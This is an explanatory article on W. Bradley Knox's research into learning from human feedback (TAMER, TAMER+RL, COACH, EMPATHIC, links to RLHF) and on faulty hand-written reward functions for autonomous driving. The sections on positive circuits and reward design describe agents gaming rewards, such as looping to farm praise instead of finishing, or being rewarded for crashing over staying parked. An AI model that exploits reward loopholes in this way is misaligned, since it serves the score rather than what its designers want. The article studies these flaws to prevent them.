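# W. Bradley Knox on Learning from Human Feedback and the Pitfalls of Reward Design

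## Training agents with approval and disapproval, 2008 to 2009

W. Bradley Knox is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. He studies the people who supply those scores, asking how a person can teach a program a task just by reacting to what it does, and how people should express what they want from it as a score. In *Brad Knox*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, he says he has mostly worked on how humans can communicate what they want to AI. His 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, addressed the question of teaching. It grew out of TAMER, a training method that he and the computer scientist Peter Stone introduced in 2008.

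### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning problem consists of an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which responds to them. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number called the reward. The formal name for such a problem is a Markov decision process. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

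*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, illustrates this with a robot that crosses a small grid to reach a charging station and receives a small negative reward for every step. In a three-by-three version, the robot starts in one corner and the charger is in the opposite corner. The nine cells are the states, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The reward function gives a number to each step, here always −1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "go right until you reach the wall, then go up". A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task, and the return is the sum of its rewards. The shortest route takes four moves and has a return of −4, while a six-move detour has a return of −6. An agent that maximises return will therefore settle on a short route without being told which way to go.

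Most versions of the problem also have a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The agent multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth about −3.44 and the detour about −4.69, so the short route still ranks higher. A smaller γ makes the agent focus more on immediate rewards, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes, and at γ = 0 only the next reward counts. The robot in the grid would then have no basis for choosing a direction, because every move from every cell earns −1. TAMER nevertheless sets γ to 0, and the reason this works is central to the method.

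Reinforcement learning is slow because of credit assignment, which means working out which past actions deserve the credit or blame for a reward. In checkers, the reward may be 0 until the last move, so the agent has to play many games to find out which of its earlier moves made it lose. That is tolerable in simulation, but Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) pointed out in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that a robotic car cannot make a thousand attempts at learning to drive on mountain roads. A faster processor does not help, because the attempts themselves take time and cost money.

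### Clicker training and Cobot

Praise and blame from a person can reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. Animal trainers give this kind of feedback with a clicker, a device whose sound an animal has learned to associate with a reward, and around 2000 several groups copied the technique in software. *Interactive Training for Synthetic Characters* (Yoon, Burke and colleagues, 2000) presented an animated creature that could be clicker trained. *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters* (Blumberg, 2002) presented a simulated dog that could learn sequences of actions and link them to spoken cues. A Sony patent, *Training of autonomous robots* (Kaplan and Oudeyer, 2004), described how to teach a robot to dig by leading it through sitting, then a greeting, then the dig itself. These systems learned tricks, but their makers did not score them against an explicit measure of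 performance, so it was unclear whether the approach would work on harder tasks.

Cobot, which Stone helped design, was a software character in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as starting a conversation topic, introducing two users or launching a round of word play. Users could reward or punish it with typed commands, and hugs and spanks also counted, but with less weight. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues reported in *Cobot* that between May and October 2000 it took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users.

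Over those five months Cobot learned what its keenest trainers liked, even though its average reward fell, which would usually count as failure in reinforcement learning. One user, who gave feedback 594 times, strongly preferred the word-play rounds, and the policy Cobot learned for this person chose them with probability 0.99. Isbell and colleagues attributed the decline in reward to users' tastes drifting as the novelty wore off and to satisfied users no longer giving feedback.

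Cobot still fed the human signals into a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which treated them as ordinary rewards to add up over time. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) did much the same with an agent in a virtual kitchen, adding the human's signal to the task's own reward at each step. Knox and Stone, by contrast, did not treat human signals as rewards to add up over time.

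### How TAMER works

Knox and Stone introduced the TAMER framework ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") in *TAMER* (2008) and tried it on the video game Tetris. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), they extended it to tasks too fast for a person to judge each action separately.

A trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. This signal is the human reward, which the 2009 paper called "reinforcement" to distinguish it from the task's reward. The trainer does not need to be able to perform the task, as a demonstrator must, or to know exactly what went wrong, as an adviser must.

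The agent's part is to predict the key presses. Knox and Stone supposed that behind them lies a function H(s,a), the human reward that the trainer would give for action a in state s. The agent builds an estimate of it, Ĥ(s,a), by supervised learning, the standard technique of fitting a function to labelled examples. Here the examples are the actions the agent has taken and the labels are the human rewards they received. At every step the agent runs through the same loop:

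1. It adds up the human reward h that has arrived since the last step.
2. If h is not zero, it compares h with what the model had predicted for the last action and shifts the model's weights a little to reduce the error.
3. It observes the new state, computes Ĥ(s,a) for every available action and takes the action with the highest value.

The agent learns without using the task's own reward function. The trainer alone decides what counts as good behaviour and can change that decision during training.

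A TAMER agent also chooses actions by the human reward it expects for the present action alone, ignoring everything that might follow, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. In the grid, this left the robot helpless because every move earned −1, wherever it led. Human reward can reflect where a move leads. A trainer can see that a step away from the charger makes the route longer, and presses the disapproval key at once. A checkers teacher will likewise object to a move that loses no pieces now but loses the game later. If the trainer has already weighed the consequences, the agent need not do it again, and most of the credit assignment problem disappears. The agent's estimate only has to rank the actions available in a state as the trainer would, even if it gets the size of the human reward wrong.

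All this rests on an assumption about people, which Knox and colleagues listed in March 2009 as the first of six "conjectures" on how humans train. They said that nobody had tested these conjectures experimentally. The main evidence at the time was that agents built on the assumption learned well, which supported it only indirectly.

Step 2 of the loop skips the update when h is zero, because silence is ambiguous. The trainer may be distracted, or may have been content with the result and left. Cobot's most devoted users had gone quiet in this way. An agent that treated silence as a score of zero would slowly unlearn the behaviour that had satisfied its trainer.

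Reinforcement learning agents usually need to try actions at random now and then, since an agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest, as in step 3, may never discover a better one. Here, the trainer can get the agent to try other actions by pressing the disapproval key. Suppose the model rates three actions equally and the agent picks one that the trainer dislikes. The trainer presses the key, perhaps more than once, until the predicted value of that action falls below the other two, and the agent tries something else next time. This fails if there is a good action that the trainer does not know about, and Knox and Stone said that such cases would require some other way of choosing actions.

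Two further design choices came from thinking about how trainers behave. Someone teaching a dog to touch a spot on a wall first rewards it for walking up to the wall, and later only for touching the spot. Knox and his coauthors expected people to raise their standards for agents in the same way, which would change H during training, so they chose learning methods that update after each signal and give recent signals more weight. They also had the model score actions in states, not states alone. A version that scored only states produced no appreciable learning, probably because a trainer would have had to convey a correct ranking of every state in the task. When the model scores actions, the trainer only has to rank the few available in each state.

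Ordinary reinforcement learning code needs only a few changes to learn from a trainer's key presses. Knox and Stone published instructions for converting Sarsa(λ), a common algorithm that estimates the return to expect from each action in each state. The programmer sets the discount factor to 0, replaces the task's reward with the key presses, skips the update when there are none, and makes the agent always take the action it rates highest. The programmer also turns off the mechanism that spreads credit to earlier steps, and may make each update smaller.

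### Delayed signals

In Tetris, a trainer has time to judge each move before the next one. But a simulated car chooses an action every 150 milliseconds, so by the time the trainer presses a key, the action that prompted it is several steps in the past. Knox and Stone therefore spread each signal over the recent steps in proportion to the probability that the trainer was responding to each one.

The calculation starts from a probability distribution over the trainer's delay. Studies of human reaction times suggested that nobody responds in under 0.2 seconds, and for the car Knox and Stone took every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds to be equally likely. The credit for a step is the share of that 0.4-second window that the step covers. Counting backwards from the key press, with steps of 0.15 seconds:

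| Step began and ended (seconds before the key press) | Overlap with the 0.2 to 0.6 window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.30 to 0.15 | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.45 to 0.30 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.60 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The credits add up to 1. Each step has features, which are numbers describing the agent's state and action. The agent multiplies each step's features by that step's credit, adds the results, and treats the sum as one training example with the label h. Suppose the only features are "pushed right" and "pushed left", both weights start at zero, and the car pushed left in the oldest of the four steps and right in the other three. The sum is then 0.625 for right and 0.375 for left. With an update size of 0.1, one press of approval raises the weight for "right" by 0.0625 and the weight for "left" by 0.0375. If the trainer liked the push to the right, some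 of the praise has gone to the wrong action. Over many key presses, the good action keeps appearing while the other actions near it vary, so the error tends to average out.

The scheme applies feedback only to past behaviour. Thomaz and Breazeal had found that people also reward what they expect an agent to do next, and Knox and colleagues gave the example of an agent walking towards a cliff, where a shout of disapproval is about the fall ahead rather than the steps already taken. TAMER could not use such signals, and the written instructions for the car experiment told trainers not to give feedback for anything that had not happened yet.

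### The Tetris experiment

Nine people trained Tetris agents, five of them well versed in AI and four with no background in computer science. Nobody told them how the agent learned, and whoever trained the best player could choose between Russian vodka and a dinner paid for by Knox. The agent chose each piece's final resting place from a list of legal ones, rather than steering the piece as it fell. It described each choice by how it would change features of the board, such as the heights of the columns, the differences between neighbouring columns and the number of covered holes. While one piece fell, the trainer could judge the placement of the previous piece by pressing "p" for approval or "n" for disapproval, several times for emphasis.

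By the third game the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. Knox and Stone set this beside the published results of agents that had learned without a trainer:

| Method | Mean lines at game 3 | Mean lines at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
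| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The genetic algorithm and the cross-entropy method are forms of policy search: they try out many candidate policies over many games and build on the ones that score best. They eventually performed thousands of times better than TAMER, but had learned nothing by the time TAMER's trainers were finished. TAMER's early lead is a little less unusual than it looks in the table. Knox and Stone noted that a rejected version of the relational learner had cleared about 42 lines by its third game, though it had lost this ability by the fifth.

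Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of game five, saying they did not think they could make the agent any better, so a lack of patience did not explain its limited performance. Knox and Stone suspected the learning method, since other algorithms that make small updates of a fixed size also do badly at Tetris. Another possibility was that the features could describe an excellent policy but not an accurate model of human reward. In *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, Knox and Stone said in 2010 that an improved agent did five to ten times as well, but they offered this as an anecdote, and it would still mean clearing hundreds of lines, not hundreds of thousands. Knox demonstrated the agent so often that people began to call him "The Tetris Guy", according to Robohub's *Brad Knox*.

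### The Mountain Car experiment

In Tetris, Knox and Stone compared their results with other people's published figures. For Mountain Car, a standard test problem, they ran the competing agents themselves. In this problem, an underpowered car sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. It can push forward, push backward or do nothing. As in the grid, it earns −1 per step until it reaches the goal.

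Nineteen people each trained three TAMER agents for twenty episodes per agent, with the first agent counted as practice. The baselines were two Sarsa(λ) agents, one with settings tuned for the highest total reward over the first three episodes and the other over the first twenty. On average, the TAMER agents outperformed the three-episode baseline throughout and the twenty-episode baseline for the first five episodes, after which they performed about as well as the latter. Over all twenty episodes, they collected more total reward than either baseline.

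Agents' performance depended heavily on the trainer. Agents taught by the five best trainers consistently outperformed both Sarsa(λ) agents, while those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the twenty-episode agent. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better, so programming skill did not explain the difference.

Neither side in this comparison started from nothing. Knox and Stone had tuned the Sarsa(λ) agents over fifty or more rounds, and the comparison does not count the episodes spent on tuning. The AI students and postdocs among the trainers had instructions to drive the car themselves first, until they had a clear idea of a near-optimal strategy. For them, the experiment measured how quickly a person who already knows a good solution can teach it using two keys.

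Knox and Stone concluded from the two experiments that TAMER agents reach a good policy after very few trials, while well-tuned agents that learn on their own eventually do better, after many more. Both tasks support the claim about faster early learning. The evidence that TAMER agents peak lower comes almost entirely from Tetris, since in Mountain Car this happened only with the weakest trainers, and over a short run of twenty episodes. Knox and Stone next tried to get both advantages in one agent by using human reward early on and the task's own reward for fine-tuning, a combination they named TAMER+RL.

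## What people mean by their feedback, 2010 to 2020

TAMER treats a trainer's key press as a label on an action, while ordinary reinforcement learning adds up every reward it receives. An agent that learns from both a trainer and the task's own reward has to treat the trainer's signal in one of these ways, so the experiments on TAMER+RL also tested which way suits human reward better.

### Combining the two signals

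Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, called human reward "rich in information yet flawed" and the task's reward "informationally poor yet flawless". Trainers make mistakes and get bored, while the task's reward defines success but gives little guidance along the way. In these experiments, human training had already produced a fixed model of human reward, Ĥ, which guided a Sarsa(λ) agent as it learned Mountain Car from the task's reward. Knox and Stone tested eight ways of using Ĥ, first with a model from an average trainer and then with one from the best of the nineteen trainers in their earlier experiment.

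Four of the eight methods helped little or did harm. One, which used Ĥ to score states instead of actions, had almost no effect. Knox and Stone suggested that human reward shows which action is better in a given state, but not which states are better.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) tested the other four methods again on Mountain Car and on cart pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. Each method has a weight, β, that sets how much Ĥ counts. They compared each method's performance over the whole run and at its end with that of Sarsa(λ) alone and a TAMER agent alone.

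| Method | What the agent does with Ĥ | Mountain Car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds β × Ĥ to the task's reward | Beat Sarsa(λ), but beat TAMER only at the end | No significant gain over Sarsa(λ) |
| Q augmentation | Adds β × Ĥ to its estimates of return, both when acting and when learning | Beat Sarsa(λ), but beat TAMER only at the end | Beat both throughout |
| Action biasing | Adds β × Ĥ to its estimates of return only when choosing an action | Beat both throughout | Beat both throughout |
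| Control sharing | Takes TAMER's preferred action with probability β | Beat both throughout | Beat both throughout |

Action biasing had been the best method in 2010, and now it tied with control sharing. Both methods change the agent's actions without changing its estimates of return.

Suppose an agent using action biasing estimates a return of −100 for pushing left and −102 for pushing right, while Ĥ is −0.5 for left and +0.5 for right. With β = 10, adding βĤ to each estimate gives −105 and −97, so the agent pushes right and observes the result. In the 2010 experiments, β shrank by 2% after each episode. After 100 episodes it would be about 1.3, and if the estimates had not changed, the totals would be about −100.7 and −101.3. The agent would now push left. As β shrinks, the trainer's feedback influences the agent's choices less and the task's reward influences them more.

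Most earlier proposals for combining human reward with reinforcement learning used reward shaping, the weakest of the four methods. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) showed how it can go wrong in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*. Two of the three researchers trained agents for ten episodes, starting either immediately or after the agents had learned alone for 20 or 60 episodes. Action biasing beat Sarsa(λ) at every starting point. Reward shaping also helped at first, but the agents' performance collapsed within 50 episodes after training ended and took about 100 more to recover.

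The two methods differ in how much they discount future predicted human reward. An agent that adds Ĥ to its reward estimates the sum of two returns, one from the task's reward and one from predicted human reward, with the same discount factor for both, which is 1 in Mountain Car. If the discount factor for human reward is 0 instead, the second return is just Ĥ(s,a), which is what action biasing adds. Knox and colleagues concluded that the collapse came once the agent had had time to learn the long-run totals of predicted human reward. This supported TAMER's design, which does not sum human rewards over time.

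These agents learned from both signals at once, so the trainer could step in at any time, and β could no longer fade on a schedule. Knox and colleagues made it rise in states similar to those where the trainer had recently been active and fall elsewhere. In the 2012 version, with a maximum β of 100, a state close to recent training might get a weight of 90 and a distant one a weight of 5. Action biasing and control sharing outperformed Sarsa(λ) in every condition. However, each run needed its own training session, so data took a lot of work to collect, and Knox and Stone had only three sessions per condition, too few for statistical significance.

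### Why praise can stop an agent from finishing

Knox defended his dissertation in August 2012. In *The Defense Talk*, he asked how, and to what extent, agents can use human reward to learn tasks that take a series of decisions. The following month, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone described one reason adding up human reward fails, which they called the "positive circuits" problem.

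Trainers praise more than they punish. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) reviewed the records of 46 people who had trained Tetris or Mountain Car agents. Forty-five had given more positive reward than negative, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive reward than negative even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game.

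This bias does not trouble a TAMER agent, which only compares the actions in front of it, but it can trap an agent that values future human reward. Take the robot in the grid, whose attempt ends when it reaches the charger. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for every step towards the charger and punishes only half of the steps away from it, for an average of −0.5. From the cell next to the charger, the robot can finish and collect 1. It can also step back and forward for ever, collecting −0.5 and +1 in turn. With γ = 0.99, the second plan is worth

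(−0.5 + 0.99) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 24.6

so the robot turns back. By praising every approach, the trainer has taught it never to arrive. With these numbers the robot finishes only if γ is below about 0.82. At γ = 1 the loop is worth an infinite amount, and no bonus for reaching the charger could outweigh it.

Knox and Stone first looked for such loops in Mountain Car, using models of the nineteen original trainers' rewards as reward functions. At γ = 1, all nineteen led to the worst performance the test could record, and at γ = 0.99, eighteen did. But the trainers had trained short-sighted agents and might have adapted to them.

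In a second experiment, trainers therefore taught far-sighted agents directly. Online workers trained a simulated robot in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The robot ran VI-TAMER, an algorithm that learns Ĥ as TAMER does, then treats it as a reward function and keeps recalculating the best long-run plan. Knox and Stone randomly assigned the 42 trainers to discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell as the discount factor rose. Thirty-five of the trainers produced at least one positive circuit, including half of those who punished more than they praised.

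The trainers tried to adapt. At a discount factor (γ) of 0, all of them gave mostly positive reward, while at 0.99 and above most gave mostly negative reward. One trainer at 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

Far-sighted learning succeeded once Knox and Stone had the robot return to the start when it reached the goal, instead of ending the task, so that human reward kept counting. In the charger example, a robot that keeps repeating the short route now earns +1 on every step, worth 100 at γ = 0.99, compared with about 25 for the loop. Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, presented this as the first success of its kind. Among 107 trainers, those with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success, though the differences between discount factors below 1 were not significant.

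The far-sighted agents seemed to learn where the goal was as well as which moves to make. Of the 19 that trainers had successfully taught at γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten cells that Knox and Stone chose away from the usual route. When the researchers blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another way, while no agent with a discount factor below 0.9 did. Some agents may have passed the first test only because they had more experience of those cells. Still, an agent that learns the goal might eventually find a better solution than its trainer knows, which cannot be expected of an agent that learns only which moves the trainer approves of.

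VI-TAMER could do this because the maze had only 30 cells. It updated its plan for all of them about 40 times per move, which is impossible in a large task. When Knox and Stone switched to an algorithm that mostly considered cells near the robot, the mean number of steps to first reach the goal rose from 93 to 272. They again suspected the positive bias, because unvisited cells started with a value of 0 and the praise a robot had already received made familiar places look better than unexplored ones. They advised using short-sighted learning for practical applications and treating far-sighted learning as a research problem.

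Knox, Stone and Breazeal acknowledged in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* (2013) that short-sighted learning requires the trainer to micromanage. Knox had by then joined the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal's group at the MIT Media Lab, where they used TAMER to teach a robot named Nexi to follow its trainer or keep away. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal presented this as the first demonstration of a robot learning from free-form human feedback with no other guidance. The same algorithm learned several behaviours without modification. Knox also prototyped simple robots with lifelike behaviour at bots_alive, a robot toy company in Austin.

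### What changes a trainer's feedback

If a trainer's key press is a judgement of the action they have just seen, it should not depend much on what they believe about the learner. Knox, Glass and colleagues tested this in *How humans teach agents* (2012) by having some people teach a Tetris agent while others believed they were only critiquing a recording. The two groups gave similar feedback, which is consistent with this view.

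In a second experiment, Knox and colleagues tried to make trainers more attentive by having the agent choose actions it rated as inferior whenever feedback became sparse. Trainers gave more feedback in response, but the agents performed worse than ordinary TAMER agents.

More feedback also did not guarantee better play in a 2013 experiment by Li, Hung, Knox and colleagues, described in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*. They divided 51 people into three groups and let them train a Tetris agent as often as they liked for a week. One group saw the usual game. Another also saw a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game. The third saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty, which was high when the board looked unlike any on which the agent had received feedback.

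| Display | Feedback compared with the usual game | Mean lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| Usual game | – | 926.5 |
| Performance chart | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty chart | 390% more | 645.1 |

The increases in feedback were statistically significant but the differences in performance were not (p = 0.27 and 0.24), even though the paper's abstract presents the performance chart as an improvement. Li and colleagues suspected that people who saw the uncertainty chart were trying to lower the bars, and so gave feedback on many board positions from which the agent could learn little. They compared this with a saying from management, "you get what you measure". Even with the usual display, TAMER's Tetris player cleared about fourteen times as many lines as in 2009, with more features to describe the board and much longer training.

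James MacGlashan and colleagues challenged TAMER's view of feedback more directly in 2017. TAMER treats feedback as depending on the state and the action, but they found that it also depended on how the learner was currently behaving. A mediocre performance may please or disappoint a trainer, depending on whether the learner had been doing worse or better.

They proposed that feedback resembles an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than what the agent would achieve on average by following its current policy. Suppose one action leads to a return of 10 and the only other action leads to a return of 0. An agent that picks the good action one time in five averages a return of 2, so the good action has an advantage of 8. When the agent picks it nine times in ten, the advantage is 1, and when the agent always picks it, the advantage is 0. On this account, trainers stop giving feedback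 once an agent has learned its task because the correct action no longer has an advantage.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each signal to make the action it refers to more or less likely, and keeps no model of human reward. If they are right, early praise for a clumsy action, given because it was an improvement, stays in TAMER's model, Ĥ, until enough criticism outweighs it. Giving recent signals more weight reduces this problem but does not remove it. But Ĥ remains useful after the trainer has left and can guide a second learner, as it did in TAMER+RL.

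Knox and Stone's own maze experiment gives MacGlashan and colleagues some support. They assigned the discount factors at random, and trainers whose agents behaved differently gave a different balance of praise and punishment. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) also saw people change how they trained a simulated robot as they came to understand how it learned. The similar feedback from teachers and critics in Tetris is consistent with this, since both groups could have been judging an action against the play they had just seen.

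Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people use rewards and punishments to reinforce behaviour or to communicate what they want to a learner who can infer the teacher's intentions. They found a strong tendency to communicate. This would explain positive circuits, since a trainer presses the approval key to tell the robot it is going the right way, but the robot can go back and collect the same reward again. The finding supports TAMER's approach of not adding up the signals, but it also implies that a label on a single action misses part of what the trainer is communicating.

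People also react to an agent without trying to teach it. In 2020 Yuchen Cui and colleagues, including Knox and Stone, introduced EMPATHIC, a method for learning from such reactions. They filmed people's faces as they watched a simulated taxi make good and bad decisions, and paid them according to how well it did. They then trained a neural network to infer from the faces how good or bad the events had been, using the known rewards for those events rather than assumptions about what a smile or a frown meant. The network could rank events in the taxi task by their reward, improve the taxi's behaviour from live reactions, and judge a robot arm's movements in a task it had not trained on.

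### TAMER and RLHF

In 2017 Garrett Warnell and colleagues, including Stone, published Deep TAMER, which replaced TAMER's simple model with a deep neural network that took screen images as input. After fifteen minutes of human feedback, its agent played the Atari game Bowling better than people did. The same year Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the choices and used it to train the agent by reinforcement learning. AI developers later used this method on language models, with people comparing two responses instead of two clips.

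TAMER and the RLHF used on language models both replace a hand-written reward function with a learned model of human judgement, which can score behaviour that no person has seen. Neither Cobot nor Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen agent had such a model. But TAMER trainers react to single actions as they happen, while the people who train language models usually compare finished responses. A TAMER agent takes the action its model rates highest, whereas RLHF uses reinforcement learning to change the policy. VI-TAMER is closer to RLHF in this respect, because it learns a reward function from people and then maximises the return. Language model training is still somewhat short-sighted, like TAMER, because the reward model generally scores a whole response at once and the system does not take into account the rewards for later responses.

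In the Future of Life Institute profile, Knox writes that his dissertation "pioneered the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) approach". Cobot's designers had already trained an agent with human reward by 2000. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define RLHF as learning from human feedback instead of an engineered reward function. That definition includes TAMER, but they trace the field to preference-based reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from comparisons. That line of work began around 2011, separately from TAMER. Eyke Hüllermeier, who co-wrote the survey, helped start it, so he, like Knox, has a stake in this history.

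Christiano and colleagues cited TAMER as earlier work that also learned a reward function, though in much simpler settings. Knox can therefore claim an early version of one of RLHF's main components, but the comparisons and the large-scale reinforcement learning came from elsewhere. A speaker biography in Stanford RL Forum's *Building RLHF around psychological models of human preference* more accurately describes his contribution as "early pioneering work on human-in-the-loop reinforcement" learning.

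## Errors in hand-written reward functions, 2021 to 2026

TAMER and RLHF let people train an agent without writing a reward function, but many engineers still write one by hand. Knox began to study these functions while working with Bosch on autonomous driving. In his Future of Life Institute profile, he writes that he became interested in how to communicate people's driving preferences to a car and how existing research had done so.

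In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023; first version 2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They examined ten of them closely and needed help from the papers' authors, because only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive.

Their standard was that a reward function should rank trajectories, and gambles over trajectories, as the people concerned would. They proposed eight checks for common faults:

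1. Unsafe shaping: the function rewards ways of behaving as well as outcomes.
2. Mismatched preferences: it prefers one trajectory where people agree that another is better.
3. Undesired risk tolerance: it accepts gambles that people would refuse.
4. Learnable loopholes: trained agents show bad behaviour that the function rewards.
5. Missing attributes: it ignores something people care about, such as passengers' comfort.
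6. Redundant attributes: two of its terms measure the same outcome.
7. Trial-and-error design: the designer adjusted it until an agent behaved well.
8. Incomplete description: the published account leaves out part of the problem, such as the discount factor.

Failing any of checks 1 to 5 means the function has a fault, while failing checks 6 to 8 is only a warning.

### Rewarding methods instead of outcomes

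Reward shaping means adding reward for behaviour that the designer thinks will help, on top of reward for the desired outcome. Designers may be tempted to use it in driving, where the most important information, whether the car arrived safely, comes only at the end. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping. The designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or keeping the steering wheel straight, and penalised them for changing lanes.

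Such rules of thumb can discourage good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes applies even when a car changes lanes to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one of the papers, Jaritz and colleagues reported that their racing cars missed the best line partly because the reward function led them to always try to stay in the centre of the track.

A penalty for using fuel is open to a similar objection, because it might discourage a car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues replied that people do care about fuel, so if the weights are right, they would accept any resulting trade-off between fuel and safety. By contrast, nobody wants a car in the centre of the lane for its own sake, so an agent rewarded for staying there can collect that reward while sacrificing everything people do want.

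Some methods of shaping rewards are safe. The best known, which Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999, gives every state s a score Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For the robot in the grid, Φ could be minus the distance to the charger. With a discount factor of 1, a step towards the charger then adds 1 to the reward and a step away subtracts 1. Going back and forth therefore earns the robot nothing, whereas it earned reward when the trainer praised every approach. The bonuses along any route to the charger add up to a total that depends only on where the robot starts, so they cannot change which route is best. None of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping mentioned a safe method, and none identified which of its rewards were shaping and which measured the real goal.

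### Preferring a crash to staying parked

The check on preferences needs only two trajectories that everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In his lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox illustrated the problem with a reward function that gives +1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. A car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes has a return of +3, higher than the parked car's 0.

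Nine of the ten reward functions allowed a comparison between crashing and staying parked, and seven of those nine ranked the crash higher. One, by Jianyu Chen and colleagues, subtracted 10 points for a collision but gave almost 5 points for every tenth of a second at the ideal speed, so three tenths of a second at that speed outweighed the penalty.

The other two functions passed this check, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they would accept. Suppose a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, as in Knox's lecture. Let p be the probability of success at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

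10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 50/60 = 5/6

This function gives leaving the car parked the same score as driving with an average of five successful trips per crash. If crashes are rarer than that, driving scores higher. To compare functions, Knox and colleagues converted the break-even success rate, p, into kilometres per collision. Counting a crashed drive as half the route, five successes and one crash make 5.5 route lengths per collision, or 55 km if the route is 10 km long.

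For comparison, they estimated the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the rate of police-reported collisions in that age group by 37. None of the nine functions demanded safer driving than this. The most cautious took off at least 500 points for a collision, and more at higher speeds, yet it would still approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. (Knox's Future of Life Institute statement gives the figure as 4,000.)

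The comparison is rough because police never hear of many small collisions, and one of the nine functions was for a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply. But these problems are too small to explain a factor of 2,000. A fully trained car may still avoid crashing despite a low crash penalty, since arriving safely may earn the most reward. The low penalty matters when the car cannot yet drive safely, because driving badly then earns more than not driving.

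One objection to a heavy crash penalty is that it stops the car from learning. The car crashes often early in training, so staying still earns more reward than driving, and it never gets the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues replied that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. They also pointed out that the penalty that discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on the car's current skill, whereas what people want from a car does not. They suggested fixing the true penalty at the outset, but starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the car improves. They did not test this, and listed it among the questions for further research.

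### Designing rewards by trial and error

Knox and colleagues learned from the researchers involved that the reward functions in eight driving papers had all been designed by trial and error. The researchers wrote a function, trained an agent with it, watched what the agent did and adjusted the function, repeating this until they were satisfied. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way.

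A reward function can overfit, coming to suit one learning algorithm and its settings but working badly with others. Booth and colleagues looked for this in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it cannot eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

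Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents avoided hunger. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones). One function did at least four times as well with the lower discount factor. The researchers also compared four learning algorithms using 107 functions that experts had written, and the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. If a researcher tunes a reward function with one algorithm and then uses it to compare that algorithm with another, the result may reflect the tuning more than the algorithms.

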